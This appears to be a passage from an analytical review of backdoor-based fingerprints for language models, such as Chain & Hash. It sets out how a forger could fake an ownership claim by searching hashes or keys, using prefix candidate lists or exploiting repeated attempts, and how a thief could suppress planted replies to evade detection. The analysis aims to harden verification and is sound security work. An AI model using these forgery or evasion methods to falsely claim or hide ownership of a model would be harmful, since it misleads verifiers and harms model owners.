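Russinovich and Salem concede that a forger could adjust a single question until the hash picks the right reply. They argue that a second question makes the chance negligible, and describe guessing and heuristic search as "computationally infeasible". They didn't run a forgery attack, and at their own threshold the claim seems wrong. A forger could proceed like this:

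1. Write ten questions and record the stolen model's ten different replies.
2. Put those replies among the 256 candidates.
3. Shuffle the candidates, or change the secret key, and recompute the hashes until two questions select the replies that the model gave.

This takes about 1,500 shuffles, or 15,000 hashes, which a laptop can compute in well under a second. The forger runs the model only ten times and needs no gradients. If the verifier required all ten matches, the same search would be infeasible.

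A claimant who is allowed to write the candidates can avoid even that obstacle. Suppose ten differently worded questions all ask for the opening of the same famous speech. The forger lists the speech's first character, first two characters, and so on up to 256. Whichever candidate the hash picks, the model's output begins with it, so all ten questions match on the first try. A verifier would probably notice such a list, but the rules should still forbid it, ideally by prescribing the candidates. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which rebuilt Chain & Hash with ten questions and the two-match rule, reports that the list of replies had to be reconstructed because the official release lacks the complete list.

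### What the tests covered

Russinovich and Salem tested the owner's side by marking four models with between 3.8 and 13 billion parameters. The marked models gave the planted replies with a probability of 93.8% to 100%, compared with less than 0.05% before marking. They also gave the models seven distracting instructions, such as to answer like a pirate or discuss only the weather. Under these instructions, the probability of a planted reply stayed above 99% for random-token questions but averaged 82.8% for natural ones. A verifier who refused gibberish questions would therefore push owners towards natural ones, which are less reliable.

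The threshold is low because only two of ten planted replies survived when a second language model paraphrased the outputs. Russinovich and Salem count two matches as enough for a claim, but a forger can get that many with almost no effort.

Allowing repeated attempts at a question also makes forgery easier. Russinovich and Salem allow up to 1,000 attempts at verification and report that one retrained model needed 270. A forger could ask for a random number from 0 to 255 and list those numbers as the candidate answers. If the model chose evenly, 270 attempts would produce any given number at least once 65% of the time, so at least two matches in ten questions would be nearly certain. The verifier has to fix the number of attempts in advance and include it in the calculation.

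Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten schemes, including Chain & Hash, but only to evade verification. Their attacker serves a stolen model and blocks replies that the model gives with suspiciously high confidence. With 128 Chain & Hash questions, the attack suppressed 95% of the planted replies even under the looser matching rule, while the model lost less than 6% of its measured usefulness. About six of the 128 replies still matched, and a forger could reach that number in roughly 78,000 tries.

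This focus on evasion is common. In his slides for *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan says that research has concentrated on suspects who try to escape detection, and that protection against false accusers "needs improvement". *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) does study a kind of forgery in which a provider passes off a weak model as a strong one, but the provider retrains the weak model to imitate the strong one's replies, which changes its weights. None of these works tests a forger who leaves the model unchanged and searches for a Chain & Hash list that passes.

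### Using more questions

Longer lists could fix much of this weakness. With 200 questions and fixed candidates, 22 matches would be worth 80 bits. If a fifth of the replies survived paraphrasing, the owner would have about 40 matches. If only 5% survived, as after the suppression attack, the owner would need roughly 650 questions to reach 80 bits, and more to allow for bad luck. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues embedded 24,576 pairs, which suggests that a model can hold 650 or more, although they chose replies that were easier to learn than random ones.

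They also suggest protecting their own scheme by using a hash of the question and a secret key to choose the reply. They argue briefly that this makes false claims computationally infeasible, but they don't test it. In their usual setting the hash chooses among only three tokens, so each match adds at most 1.6 bits. If a forger could get the model to answer with one of those three, a perfect score on ten questions would take about 59,000 tries. Reaching 80 bits would take at least 51 matches, compared with ten for Chain & Hash.

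### Choosing what the answers mean

A forger may not need unusual replies. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) hide a 64-bit identity in a model's answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two plausible answers. A secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. An error-correcting code groups the 192 bits into 24 bytes and recovers the identity even if eight bytes are wrong. Hong and colleagues calculate that an unrelated model would pass with a probability of at most 2.1 × 10⁻³³, or 108 bits of rarity.

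That figure is valid only for a key that somebody fixed before seeing the model. A claimant who chooses the key afterwards can label the model's answers so that they spell the claimant's name. This forgery takes 192 queries and no search. They argue that it would work but did not run it, though it follows directly from the rules. An honest owner already keeps the model's existing answer and assigns the labels to fit for about 96 of the questions, and a forger does this for all 192.

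They propose that the owner make a timestamped commitment to the key and identity before releasing the model. The verifier then checks that the commitment predates the disputed deployment. This leaves the same gap as Adi and colleagues' rule, because a thief may still make a commitment before that deployment.

### Signatures inside the network

Cryptographic backdoors might avoid the problem of fixed lists. In the design by Goldwasser and others that inspired them, the network checks for a signature, and the backdoor activates only when the input includes a valid one. An owner could then sign a new message chosen by the verifier, which a forger without the private key couldn't do. The verifier would have to test whether the signature caused the response, since an adversarial example can also cause a strange answer.

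*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) proposes such a watermark for neural networks in general. The researchers say it resists an adversary with black-box access, but that the proofs for their defensive uses "need further studies". Black-box resistance wouldn't cover a forger who has the weights and can build a second signature check into the copy.
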